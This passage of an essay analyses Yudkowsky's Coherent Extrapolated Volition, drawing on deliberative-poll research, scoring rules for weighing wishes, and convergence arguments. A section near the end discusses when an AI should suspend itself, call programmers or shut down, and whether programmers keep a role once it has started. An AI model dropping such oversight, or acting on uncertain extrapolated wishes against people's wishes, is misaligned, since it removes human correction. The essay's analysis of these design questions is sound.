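The AI doesn't have to include every social force. For example, Yudkowsky writes that it might "not search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show". To model entertainment faithfully, the AI would have to predict which shows producers would invent and which viewers would prefer. After fifty simulated years of competition for attention, the winning show might be more gripping than anything now on television, and people's extrapolated wishes would partly depend on it.

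Yudkowsky left this choice to CEV itself, and said that social forces count if people want them to. Presumably the AI would ask people which kinds of influence should shape their volitions, just as it asks which of their desires should count, and in both cases the answer depends on when it asks. A slaveholder in 1800 might have excluded abolitionist pamphlets as agitation. If the AI waits until people have spent fifty simulated years with trash-talk television, they may defend it. If it asks after adding knowledge but before adding any social contact, people extrapolated in isolation would set the rules for everyone's social life.

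People may also disagree about what to exclude. Suppose 70% want to leave out religious preaching and 30% consider it the main source of kindness in their lives. A simulated world that everyone shares must either include the preachers or leave them out. The programmers also have to choose a starting point before anyone can object to it. The obvious choice is the present mix of media, schools and governments, which favors whoever controls them now.

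### Three ways to grow up together

Yudkowsky didn't specify what growing up together would involve, and his remarks fit at least three procedures. The AI could simulate one shared history, extrapolate people separately but let them consult one another, or forecast the opinions of the population as a whole.

A shared history, in which everyone now alive lives another fifty years in the same world, is closest to the wording of the condition, but it is also the hardest on small cultures. Arbital includes uncontacted tribes among the people to extrapolate, and a shared history would probably bring them into contact with everyone else. Suppose the 200 members of a tribe rate the importance of some custom at 10, the other eight billion people rate it at 0, and each person's rating moves a tenth of the way toward the world average every year. After fifty years the tribe's rating is 10 × 0.9⁵⁰,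 or about 0.05, while the world average has barely moved. Without anyone having outvoted the tribe, the AI would find almost perfect agreement that the custom doesn't matter.

Real people don't simply average their opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) points out that classic averaging models predict consensus, and that a later model adds stubbornness so that disagreement can last. If the tribe's members always give half the weight to their original view, their rating stays near 5. The custom's survival then depends on how stubborn the AI makes people, and someone has to decide whether stubbornness is loyalty or a failure to learn. Absorption isn't always bad. A tribe might give up a cruel custom because outsiders had good arguments against it, or give up its language because all the jobs were elsewhere. The extrapolated members might be content in both cases,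 so asking them afterward wouldn't show which kind of change had happened.

If people only consult one another, the tribe is safer. Its members could hear what outsiders think without living among them, and their wishes would still come from their own way of life. But nobody can consult everyone, since an hour with each of eight billion people would take more than 900,000 years. If the AI sorted people at random into groups of 13, about 88% of the groups would include nobody from a minority that makes up 1% of the world. Someone would have to design the groups so that minorities are heard. The AI would also need a rule for whether Ann consults Ben as he is now or as he would become. If she consults him as he is now, he may pass on his mistakes, but what he would become depends on what he has heard from her.

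The AI could avoid simulating each person's life by forecasting the population as a whole, which Yudkowsky regarded as an approximation. He described individual minds and their interaction because they define the answer he wanted, but the AI might only estimate the result for a "statistical aggregate" of humankind. He said he would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part, but guessed that CEV could work without that.

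Such a forecast could be accurate for humankind as a whole but wrong about an entire small nation, because two percentage points of the world's population is 160 million people. Both versions of CEV let a small group's strong objection outweigh a larger group's mild preference, so the AI would need to forecast how strongly people feel as well as how many agree, and find the small groups whose feelings differ from everyone else's.

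### Why a population might be easier to predict

Yudkowsky thought the AI might predict some wishes of a whole planet much more reliably than those of one person. He considered it practically impossible to predict that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now. But he gave an example in which the AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would accept a certain proposition.

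He gave no calculation, but the usual reason is that individual surprises cancel out. Suppose each of six billion people has an 80% chance of agreeing, and one person's answer has no connection with another's. The AI can't say what any particular person will conclude, but the share who agree has a standard deviation of only

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 6,000,000,000) ≈ 0.000005,

or 0.0005 percentage points. The range in Yudkowsky's example is over a thousand times wider than that.

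Growing up together undermines this argument, because people who influence one another no longer answer independently. If r is the average correlation between two people's answers, the standard deviation in a very large population is about √(0.8 × 0.2 × r), and adding more people doesn't reduce it. The 99% range stays within 78% to 82% only if r isn't much more than 0.0004. If r is 0.01, still a very weak correlation, the range widens to roughly 70% to 90%.

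The uncertainty can be much worse than that. Suppose the AI simulates a shared history 100 times. In 60 runs, a new moral movement gains the support of 95% of the world. In the other 40, it stalls at 5%, perhaps because its founder gave one bad speech. Average support is 59%, but no run ends near 59%. People mostly agree in every run, but the AI can't predict which view they would agree on.

Yudkowsky accepted that social interaction is probably impossible to predict in the real world, but thought a single person's volition was no easier to predict. He wanted the AI to calculate the spread of possible results and rely only on what it could predict. He guessed that people's wishes were more likely to converge where the need was more obvious. A wish to stop a deadly epidemic would probably appear in all 100 runs, whatever happened to the movement.

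### What discussion does to disagreement

Researchers can't observe how humankind would grow up over another fifty years, but they have studied small groups talking for a few hours or days. In a review of eighty papers cited by Goyal and colleagues, discussion increased polarization in about half and reduced it in the rest. The effect seems to depend largely on who takes part and what rules they follow.

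*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a study of 63 people from two cities in Colorado. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Sunstein thinks such shifts happen because members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side and adjust their views to fit in. The sample was small, but the result shows how people who grow up farther together could move away from everyone else's views.

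A deliberative poll is meant to prevent this. The organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, mix them in moderated small groups, let them question experts who disagree, and survey them again. The participants don't have to reach a joint decision, and they answer in private, so they have less reason to follow the crowd. In September 2019, 523 registered American voters completed a deliberative poll in Dallas called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with 844 people who only answered the surveys.

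Of the 47 policy proposals they discussed, 26 had sharply divided the parties beforehand. On these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had taken the strongest possible positions on opposite sides, and most of each party leaned toward the same side as those members. After the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic opposition also grew, from 58% to 75%, but Republicans moved further, so the gap between the parties shrank from 3.75 to 2.33 on an 11-point scale. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew from 4.59 to 4.98.

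On all 26 proposals, the most extreme participants came closer together than similar people in the comparison group. The comparison is needed because people who begin at the end of a scale can move only inward, so they would be expected to moderate somewhat even without discussion. Discussion had less effect on the 21 proposals that hadn't sharply divided the parties, and the parties moved significantly closer on only five of them.

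The Dallas weekend also supports Yudkowsky's claim about niceness. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party on a "thermometer" scale. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the comparison group's ratings hardly changed. Participants who started with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. However, these voters came from one country and met in a hotel with trained moderators, while a simulated society would also include their arguments at home, without a moderator.

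Most of the change in policy opinions didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average on immigration fell from 4.34 before the weekend to 3.17 just after it, then rose to 4.01 by July 2020. When participants were compared with people who hadn't attended, the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear, although participants still voted differently in the 2020 election. Fishkin and his coauthors note that participants had gone back to their usual friends and media during a nasty campaign.

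An AI modeling these people would have to determine whether their volitions were closer to their views on Sunday afternoon in Dallas or to their views ten months later. If they would want to exclude the campaign's influence, as they might exclude trash-talk television, their Sunday views seem closer. But their opinions may have faded because a single weekend never persuaded them very deeply.

In a smaller deliberative poll in Philadelphia in June 2025, 175 Pennsylvanians answered the same 65 questions before and after hearing from officials and discussing policy, in a much more controlled setting than most voters encounter (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Votebeat (2025) reports that Democratic support for requiring voters to have a photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship rose from under half to 57%.

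Goyal and colleagues studied whether the same people stay on the same side after talking, which most of this research ignores. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before talking and 4, 5 and 6 afterward. They have moved closer together but kept their order. If instead the person who started at 2 ends at 6 and the person who started at 8 ends at 4, the final average and range are the same, but those two people have changed sides. Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how far people keep their order, is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

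Two large online deliberative polls, with 6,342 and 1,529 people, together covered 32 countries. On 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, people who took part in discussions changed their order more than people who only answered the surveys twice. The survey-only groups consistently moved closer together, while the discussion groups sometimes converged and sometimes diverged. So discussion can change many people's minds without much changing the overall distribution of opinion, which gives some support to the idea that a population is easier to predict than a person.

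In a third poll, with 617 participants in 116 groups, Goyal and colleagues compared 6,232 statements from the discussions with later changes of opinion. Groups tended to move toward the position their members had voiced more support for, and even people who hadn't spoken on the topic moved that way. The link was stronger when speakers gave better justifications, but not when they brought up new points. The researchers couldn't establish cause, but the result suggests that an AI can't model a conversation just by listing the new facts people hear in it.

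### Leaving the clause out

Arbital's 2016 version leaves out the condition of growing up together, both from its list of ways to extrapolate an individual, where the omission would be natural, and from its summary of CEV as a whole.

The condition that people be extrapolated together may be partly redundant. Someone who knew everything the AI knows would know what other people think and feel, and someone who had considered all the arguments would have considered any that a neighbor could offer. If people were extrapolated separately, the programmers wouldn't have to decide the details of a shared history, such as what is on television. The tribe would keep its custom unless facts, arguments or self-knowledge changed its members' minds. People's answers would also be less correlated, which should make the whole population easier to predict.

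The drawback is losing whatever changes people besides facts and arguments. Fishkin and colleagues chose discussion partly because, in earlier deliberative polls that separated the two, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Talking with other people may change opinions in a way that information can't. It could also be that real people ignore a briefing paper until they have to discuss it with someone who disagrees. In that case, idealized people who had considered all the arguments wouldn't need the discussion. The warmer feelings in Dallas would be harder to reproduce without discussion, since something other than argument probably led the participants to like their opponents more.

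Even under the 2016 wording, the AI can't extrapolate each person entirely alone. A six-month-old doesn't have the language to consider an argument, so the AI has to model some kind of upbringing, with particular parents in a particular culture. For adults, it could let each extrapolated person choose whom to consult, if anyone. Many would probably want to talk to their families before deciding what a superintelligence should do. But Fred might talk to everyone except Steve and Steve's daughter, who may be the people most likely to change his mind.

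## When an extrapolated wish is firm enough to act on

When the AI extrapolates people's volitions, some of the wishes it predicts for each person are much firmer than others. It may be nearly certain that Fred would want the diamond, fairly sure that he would want Steve to live, and able only to guess what music he would like in a thousand years. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how firm a wish is and some rules for how far the AI may act on it.

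### Spread, muddle and distance

**Spread** is high when the AI can't predict what a person would want. For example, the AI might predict a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, where the outcome could depend on quantum events, facts the AI doesn't know or a calculation too long to finish. The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* contrasts this with a 0.001% chance, which involves almost no spread because the AI can safely assume you won't want the banana. At 99.999%, it could just as safely assume you will. For a yes-or-no question, one could measure spread as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes. That gives 0.21 for the 30% banana, a maximum of 0.25 at 50%, and almost 0 when p is close to 0 or 1.

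**Muddle** is high when a wish contradicts itself. Suppose you wouldn't want a banana if you got one, but would complain if you didn't. The AI might predict both reactions with complete confidence, so the wish has no spread, but the AI still can't please you. Learning more about you may reduce spread, but it won't reduce this muddle, because the contradiction is in you rather than in the AI's model of you.

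**Distance** is measured from your actual decision, which Yudkowsky called "ground zero". You would readily agree with a short-distance wish if someone explained it, as Fred would with his wish for box B. You would need a lot of education and argument before you agreed with a medium-distance wish, such as Fred's wish to spare Steve. Your present self would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible, rather than outrageous or annoying.

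Yudkowsky also counted uncertain steps in the extrapolation as distance, although uncertainty is different from difficulty of explanation. A long mathematical proof may take years to teach even if every step is certain. "You would love sailing if you had grown up by the sea" takes one sentence to explain, but it relies on a guess about a childhood that never happened. Yudkowsky didn't say how to combine uncertainty and difficulty of explanation into one measure.

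### What the improvements do to a wish

The improvements in the definition of CEV can make a wish firmer in one way and weaker in another. If the AI tells its model of Fred where the diamond is, the result is predictable and easy to explain. If it tells him everything a superintelligence knows, he ends up very far from his present self and may be less predictable, since he can choose among thousands of ways of life he had never heard of. Knowledge can also reveal a muddle. A voter who wants lower taxes, higher spending and no borrowing may not notice the conflict until someone adds up the figures.

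More time to think should help people resolve such conflicts, but they may end up far from where they started. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes using a probabilistic reasoning program to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs. He found that replacing one belief at a time with a more consistent one sometimes led to a set very different from the original, even when a consistent set existed close by. People who revise their opinions one by one might drift in the same way. The AI could look for the nearest consistent set of wishes instead, but then it would no longer be predicting what the person would conclude.

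Fred's wish to be a better person removes a contradiction, because he can't both hate nobody and want Steve dead out of hatred. But Yudkowsky thought extrapolating such a wish could add considerable distance. Growing up with other people also adds distance and more chance events, though friends may point out contradictions that Fred wouldn't have noticed alone.

The further the AI extrapolates people's wishes, the weaker its grounds for acting on them, so it shouldn't extrapolate as far as possible. Yudkowsky suggested a starting rule that would extrapolate people far enough for their medium-distance wishes to agree and let their long-distance selves veto the outcome.

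### Agreement is not a head count

Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as their wishes rest on stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. People with no view presumably don't count on either side.

If 60% of humanity wanted something only weakly and in a muddled way, Yudkowsky thought that firm and consistent opposition from 10% might be enough to counter them. He gave no formula, but a simple scoring rule can illustrate the idea:

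weight = share of people × strength × (1 − muddle)

Strength and muddle run from 0 to 1. If the majority's preference has a strength of 0.2 and a muddle of 0.5, its weight is 60 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 6. If the minority's preference has a strength of 0.9 and no muddle, its weight is 10 × 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 9, so the minority wins. The majority would win instead if its muddle were below 0.25, or if the minority's strength were below 0.6.

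This rule treats both sides alike, whereas Yudkowsky wanted countering coherence to be easier than creating it. One could double the weight of the opposition. A majority with no muddle would have a weight of 12, which is more than the opposition's original 9 but less than its doubled weight of 18.

Arbital applies the same idea to animals. Most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. If 95% of people wanted to allow a cruel practice with a strength of 0.05 and 5% opposed it with a strength of 1, the weights would be 4.75 and 5, and the practice would be blocked even without any doubling. But the weights would be the same if the 5% opposed a cure for aging because they thought death was good for people. Extrapolation should remove objections that depend on factual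 mistakes, but any that remain count in proportion to their strength, whatever they are about.

But an objection can't be an absolute veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a rule that ranks one option above another only when everybody does gives each person a veto. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a plan, the AI should expect eight objections. The chance of getting none would be about 0.03%, so an AI that needed unanimity would hardly ever act.

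*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes extrapolating only a small group, such as Nobel Prize winners in science, to make agreement easier. It argues that muddle and spread make it harder to design a program that produces any output, and that similar people with few conflicting goals would have less of both. Similar people probably would agree more, but spread and muddle also occur within one person, and a prizewinner can be as muddled about everyday matters as anyone else. Agreement within such a group is also weak evidence that everyone else would agree.

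### Comparing how strongly people feel

The scoring rule only works if the minority's 0.9 and the majority's 0.2 are on the same scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that the standard mathematics of preference doesn't provide a common scale. Suppose Alice is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob between beer and vodka. Each person's choices may reveal how much they care about one thing compared with another, but the unit is arbitrary. Bob's numbers would describe his choices equally well if they were all multiplied by ten, so we can't conclude from the numbers that Alice cares twice as much about her choice as Bob does about his.

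According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing how strongly different people want things had no meaning, while Amartya Sen argued for using richer information than people's rankings. CEV depends on Sen being right, because with rankings alone, the AI would know only that 60% of people want one thing and 10% want the opposite, and would have no reason to side with the 10%.

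One common remedy, the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Suppose a new road would spoil Ann's view and demolish Ben's house. If the AI applies the rule to this question alone, Ann's objection counts as much as Ben's. *Statistical normalization methods*, which deals mainly with the similar problem of weighing rival moral theories, shows that rescaling separately for each decision can also produce advice as circular as the pizza preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

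The AI could instead apply the rule across all the situations people might face. Ann's view would then take up very little of her scale, which seems right. But if Ben considers torture a million times worse than losing his house, the house would take up only about a millionth of his scale, and his objection to the road would hardly count. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favors giving everyone's scores the same variance, but that rule could let one man with a single favorite option outvote eight billion people.

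An AI that can read brains might do better than one that only sees choices, because it could compare Ann's distress with Ben's directly. That won't be enough for CEV, though, because Yudkowsky wanted a settled philosophy to count as well as strong emotion. A lifelong pacifist may feel calmer about a war than a football fan feels about a penalty kick, so the AI would need some way to measure conviction and emotion on the same scale.

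### Preventing and promoting

Influence is what the AI does to the world based on coherent wishes. Yudkowsky wrote that it takes less influence to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures than to direct humanity into one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Measured in bits, the standard unit of information, ruling out one future and leaving people the other 999 takes log₂(1000/999) ≈ 0.0014 bits. Steering them into a single future takes log₂(1000) ≈ 10 bits, nearly 7,000 times as much, because it rules out the other 999.

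The amount of agreement the AI needs follows the same pattern. It needs more agreement as the range of futures it would steer people into gets narrower. When it is steering them away from a range of futures, a narrower range requires less agreement, and the warning can come from more distant future selves. The AI could prevent one particular disaster with fairly little agreement, but to have everyone move to Lisbon and learn the cello, it would need almost everyone to want that.

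Many small acts of prevention can add up to a large act of steering. If the AI rules out 999 of 1,000 possible futures one at a time, each because a few people object to it, the one that remains may be one nobody wanted. To avoid this, the AI would have to keep a running total of its influence, which Yudkowsky's rules don't mention.

### The cheesecake case

The AI also has to be more cautious when people's distant future selves would want something done than when they would want something stopped. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons no one today could comprehend. He thought this might not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

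An ordinary calculation of expected value could easily favor promoting cheesecake. Suppose cheesecake is worth 1,000 to the distant selves, with a probability of 0.8, and a life full of it harms present people by 100. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 1,000 − 100 = 700, which favors promoting it. To avoid that conclusion, the AI has to give wishes less weight the more distant they are, and the weight has to fall faster for "do this" than for "don't do that".

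Suppose the distant selves are five steps away from present people. The force of a "do this" halves at each step, and it has to stay above 0.6 for the AI to act on it. A "don't do that" loses only a tenth of its force at each step and has to stay above 0.2. None of these numbers are Yudkowsky's.

- Promoting cheesecake: 0.8 × 0.5⁵ = 0.025, far below 0.6.
- Protecting cheesecake: 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47, well above 0.2.

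Both cases would pass at ground zero, since 0.8 is above both thresholds. After one step, the case for promoting cheesecake falls to 0.4 and fails, but the case for protecting it still passes after thirteen steps.

The usual justification for such a difference is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If the distant selves turn out not to care about cheesecake, the AI will have done little harm by protecting it but a lot by filling people's lives with it. The argument is stronger for things that nobody can make again, such as a language that everyone has forgotten, than for cheesecake, which people could bake again if they still had the recipe.

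The AI would still have to work out what counts as destroying a cheesecake, because eating one destroys it. It should stop people from eating cheesecakes if the distant selves value them as objects, but not if they value the taste. Present people can't help it decide, since they don't understand the wish.

The 80% may already include the doubt about each step. If each of the five steps has about a 95.6% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.956⁵ ≈ 0.8. If the AI then also reduces the wish's force for distance, it counts the same doubt twice. The extra reduction might be justified if it reflects a worry that the whole method is wrong, but someone would have to decide how large that worry should be.

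### Whether "no" protects the present

Making "yes" harder than "no" favors existing arrangements, which can stay until enough people object, while new ones need strong agreement. But the rules don't define what counts as preventing something. Yudkowsky strongly disliked that people age, grow weak and die. Ending aging would need very broad agreement if it counts as creating a new kind of human life, but much less if it counts as preventing deaths.

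A "no" can also change the present drastically. Suppose people's distant selves objected equally to sending children to school and to leaving people ignorant of physics, two of the customs that Yudkowsky thought might later look bad. The AI could close the schools more easily than it could teach everyone physics because closing schools counts as stopping something, not because the change would be smaller or the objection stronger.

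Goertzel's version of the story about Fred and Steve shows how a "no" could affect someone's private life. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. The AI finds that he is really drawn to Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and that without this attraction he would be disgusted with his earlier self. The reasoning that saved Steve implies that Fred's volition doesn't include marrying Susie. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him, and he supposed that most people would be too.

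*Coherent Aggregated Volition* also argues that the answer could depend on how someone sets a weighting parameter in CEV. To use the illustrative numbers from the cheesecake case, suppose there is a 70% chance that a Fred three steps away would reject the marriage. If his objection loses a tenth of its force at each step, its force is 0.7 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.51, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2. If it loses four tenths at each step, its force is 0.7 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.15, and the wedding goes ahead.

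CEV acts on humanity's wishes, not Fred's alone, so one later Fred's regret might not be enough to stop a wedding. Most people would care little whether Fred marries Susie but might object strongly to an AI that broke up engagements. Their objection would also be a "no", so making "no" easier than "yes" doesn't help the AI choose between their objection and the later Fred's.

### When the AI must not guess

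Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky called chaos. When the chaos is too high, a young Friendly AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky didn't include distance in this rule. If the AI is quite sure of a consistent wish that nobody today can understand, it should do very little about the wish, but it has no reason to switch itself off.

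The AI doesn't need to shut down over a single unpredictable wish if it can leave the choice open. Suppose there is an even chance that Fred will decide to farm his marsh or to keep it for the birds. Draining it now would be ideal if he decides to farm and terrible if he doesn't, while leaving it alone is acceptable either way. In a later comment, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition. If the extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and not try to decide for itself. It would presumably need to stop only when it couldn't tell which paths were acceptable.

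If the AI calls a programmer because it can't tell what humanity wants, and the programmer supplies the answer, the programmer has decided for everyone, which Yudkowsky ruled out. So the programmer could presumably look for a fault in the AI's model or turn the AI off, but not supply the answer. Once the programmers have irrevocably started the AI, they no longer have a special role, so the AI could only suspend itself or shut down.

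Stopping is safest before the AI has done anything. Suppose it has spent two months holding back an epidemic when its predictions of people's wishes become chaotic. If it switches off, the epidemic returns. A controlled shutdown would require handing the work to someone, and people's wishes about whom to trust with it could be just as chaotic.

The rule also doesn't protect against errors the AI doesn't notice, such as trusting a bad model of people. Yudkowsky called forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no". For the errors the AI does notice, refusing to guess seems right, since he was trying to find out what humanity wants and a forced answer wouldn't show that.

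### The missing numbers

Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" and expected more elegant principles to replace them as he worked out more of the theory. Two days after writing the rules about coherence and influence, he moved them out of the core of the first program. Any first program still needs some way to tell a firm wish from a guess, but the essay gives no units for the three measures, no method of combining them and no thresholds for acting.

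Goertzel's own proposal shows how many choices this involves. He wanted an AI to search for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, similar on average to the sets people hold, and well supported by evidence. Even with four criteria, someone has to choose a type of average, a logic for testing consistency, a measure of simplicity, a measure of evidence and perhaps a weight for each criterion. Goertzel considered this freedom an advantage. He accepted that different groups might argue for different settings, and he strongly suspected that CEV would have as many settings if anyone stated it as precisely.

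Such arguments are a more serious problem for CEV, because they could give people a motive to fight over the starting program, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. People can easily see whom a threshold favors without predicting what CEV would decide. Anyone who is happy with the world has a reason to want a high threshold for "yes", and anyone dying of a disease that the AI could cure has a reason to want a low one.

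The exact thresholds wouldn't matter for every wish. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza toppings. With any sensible thresholds, the AI would prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The programmers could run the procedure with a wide range of settings and let the AI act only when all of them produced the same result. People would then have less to gain from controlling any one setting. But requiring agreement across all settings before any change would make the AI favor the world as it is even more strongly.

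## Whether people's wishes would agree, and what to do where they do not

Thresholds for acting matter only if people's extrapolated wishes agree often enough to reach them. People frequently asked Yudkowsky how CEV would force everyone's wishes to agree. He replied that it wouldn't force anything, since its purpose was to find out what humankind wants. But he expected people to agree more after extrapolation than they do today, for these reasons:

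- Some disputes come from errors of fact or reasoning.
- Some come from impulses that would matter less if people were who they wish they were.
- Some come from decisions that people wouldn't want the AI to count.
- Goodwill adds up across people, while hatreds cancel out.

### How far each reason goes

Better facts and reasoning mostly settle disputes about means. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. They would agree if they both knew what would happen. But suppose one of them thinks death is bad only because of the happiness it cuts off, while the other thinks it is wrong to end a life even at the person's request. They could agree about every consequence and still vote differently, because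 they have different ultimate values, meaning what they want for its own sake.

More thought can even create disagreement between people who used to agree. Suppose Ann and Ben both believe that causing suffering for fun is always wrong, that fish suffer when caught, and that there is nothing wrong with fishing for fun. When someone points out that these beliefs conflict, Ann gives up fishing, while Ben decides that causing suffering for fun is sometimes all right.

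Leaving out the impulses and decisions that people disown will bring their wishes closer together only if they disown the same ones. People don't always do so, since Fred wants to lose his hatred and the young gang member wants to lose his pity.

Yudkowsky argued that hatreds cancel, citing Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. In each case the two sides want opposite things, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King reinforce each other because both men loved everyone. If ten equal groups stood in a ring and each hated only the group to its left, 10% of people would support any given wish to harm a group and the 10% it would harm would oppose it, while 100% could support a general wish for everyone to do well.

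But if nine of the groups hate the tenth, the wish to harm it has 90% support. Hatred adds up just as love does when people direct it at the same target. Yudkowsky's examples don't cover this case, because they are all feuds between two sides. A small minority with many enemies would have to rely on extrapolation to weaken the hatred itself.

The wishes of people who mean well can conflict too. A missionary and a doctor may both love everyone in a village but disagree about whether to risk the villagers' lives to save their souls. Knowledge might settle whether the villagers have souls, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between someone who mainly wants people to be happy and someone who mainly wants them to be free.

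### The case against convergence

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people, even in reasonably good conditions and with superintelligent advisers, would come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They argue that today's wide agreement on the value of health, wealth and autonomy is weak evidence about what people would want in the end.

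Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With enough technology, though, the first might aim for a uniform state of bliss in which people hardly have preferences any more, which the second would consider a disaster.

People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but the US government pressed it hard to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If CEV extrapolates people as growing up together, such pressure may keep producing agreement, and someone has to decide whether that agreement should count.

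People have done little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who started from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. If two walkers' directions differ by one degree, they are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. The views of people who can redesign their own minds could diverge much further.

The essay's main argument has two cases, depending on whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, people might all discover them, but the truth could be so alien that few would want to act on it. If there are not, people have nothing outside themselves to converge on. Even two people who end up wanting as much pleasure as possible would need to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to reflect in the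 same way, for example by agreeing on how much weight to give intuition and simplicity. According to the essay, expecting shared human preferences to settle all this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

The second possibility applies to CEV. Yudkowsky equated what is right for each person with the result of extrapolating that person, so he couldn't count on an independent moral fact to make people's extrapolated wishes agree. In 2004 he thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of what to care about exists. He relied instead on what human minds have in common.

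The argument about motivation bears less on CEV. Forethought doubts that people would follow the advice of their more reflective selves, and compares giving it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Under CEV, the AI doesn't have to persuade the priest, because it acts on what he would conclude. The priest could still stop it if he wouldn't want his reflective self to count.

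The walking comparison also assumes that nothing pulls people back together. A commenter on a forum post by Oleg Trott imagines a landscape that looks like one broad valley from a distance but has many small hollows. People twice as smart who thought for ten times as long might all head downhill in the same direction. With unlimited time and intelligence, they could end up in different hollows. If this guess is right, the AI would find more agreement by extrapolating people a moderate distance than as far as possible.

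### Agreeing on emergencies

Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a much higher standard than CEV needs to meet. They want a future that achieves most of the value it could, and they think this target is so narrow that even small disagreements would make people miss it. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, partly because people who disagree could trade with one another. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) notes that if the path to the best futures is that narrow, avoiding catastrophe might require radical action.

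Yudkowsky mainly wanted "emergency first aid", which requires much less agreement than settling every question would. Suppose two people have a 95% chance of agreeing on any one question, such as whether to stop an epidemic, and their answers to different questions are unrelated. The chance that they agree on all of 100 questions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

Forethought makes a similar point with ranked lists of improvements. Two views might both start with curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, but further down, the lists have no more items in common. The best future on one view may then rule out the best future on the other. So the essay's case against convergence allows for considerable agreement at the top of the lists, which is the agreement Yudkowsky needed most.

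However, an emergency measure can favor one side of a disagreement. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes people who think a great future must remain recognizably human, and others who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes. If the AI prevents one by banning new artificial minds forever, it gives the first group the future it wanted and rules out the second group's. A temporary ban would only delay the future the second group wants.

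### When people want nothing in common

Where people's wishes don't agree, CEV should leave their options open. Yudkowsky accepted that their wishes might disagree on everything, and that there might be nothing humanity can be said to want in the relevant sense.

By 2016 Yudkowsky found it harder to believe that people's wishes would fail to agree on anything. Arbital compares the problem to fetching juice for two people when you can bring only one kind. You look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you look for a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, perhaps flipping a coin to decide who gets their way. If people are starving, you can always give them pizza. If the AI reports that people have no coherent wish to avoid being turned into paperclips, the programmers have probably defined "want" badly.

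This reply is convincing about paperclips, but it gives programmers a reason to reject any result they find implausible and try another definition. In 2004 Yudkowsky had allowed the starting program to try more than one definition of "want", but only under strict conditions:

- It looks only for agreement and has no other requirement for the answer.
- It has few definitions to try.
- It accepts a definition that produces enough agreement, rather than searching for the one that produces the most.
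- No definition may force people's wishes to agree when they don't.
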